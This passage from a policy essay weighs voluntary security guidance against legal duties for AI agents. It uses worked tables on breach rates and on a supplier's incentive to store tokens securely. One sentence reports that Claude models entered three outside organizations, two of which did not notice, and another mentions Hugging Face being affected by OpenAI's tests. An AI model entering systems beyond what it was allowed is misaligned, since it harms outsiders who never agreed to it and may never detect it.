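An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and a guide changes neither figure.

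| Group | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that follow the guide | 900 | 100 | 19 |
| 1,000 that don't | 200 | 800 | 82 |

Companies that follow the guide could have 77% fewer breaches even if the guide did nothing for them. The real figure of 92% probably reflects both the guide's effect and existing differences between companies, since measures such as installing updates do close known holes. A better study would compare similar companies before and after a customer required some of them to comply. A study of agents would also have to count near-misses and harm to outsiders, which don't show up in a company's own insurance claims.

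### Guides or legal duties

Voluntary guidance has an advantage when the technology changes quickly. For example, the July 2026 version of MCP deprecated dynamic registration. A 2025 law requiring that method would have forced companies to choose between complying and using the better design. Guidance can also suit different users. A three-person shop and a bank shouldn't need the same controls for an agent that orders stationery, and CCIA's objection to blanket rules is persuasive in such cases.

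The case for duties is that some companies have little reason to follow a guide. In a hypothetical example, the supplier of a chat agent stores tokens for 700 customers. A better token store would cost the supplier $200,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the supplier $2 million and the customers $35 million in total, or $50,000 each.

| Whose losses count | Loss from one theft | Yearly benefit of the better store | Worth $200,000? |
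|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's only | $2 million | $40,000 | No |
| The supplier's and the customers' | $37 million | $740,000 | Yes |

The supplier may understand the guide perfectly and still decide against the better token store. More detailed advice would not change that decision, but a contract that made the supplier pay for its customers' losses would. Opponents of new rules can reasonably reply that customers are free to demand such contracts. Large customers often can, but the pump maker has little bargaining power over a big software company and may not know enough about the token store to ask the right question.

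Contracts do even less for outsiders. Hugging Face had no chance to negotiate the safeguards on OpenAI's tests. An outsider could sue after an attack, but it would first have to find out whose agent was responsible. Two of the three organizations that Claude models entered hadn't noticed the intrusion.

A legal duty may lead companies to concentrate on the paperwork that an inspector will see, and a large company can absorb the expense of complying more easily than a small competitor. These problems are worst for rules that prescribe a particular technique. A duty to notify outsiders whose systems an agent has entered would be narrower and would not become outdated when a protocol changed. It would also affect companies that ignore every voluntary guide, provided somebody could detect a failure to report. It would still need a threshold, since an agent that opens one wrong web page shouldn't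 trigger the same notice as one that copies a customer database.
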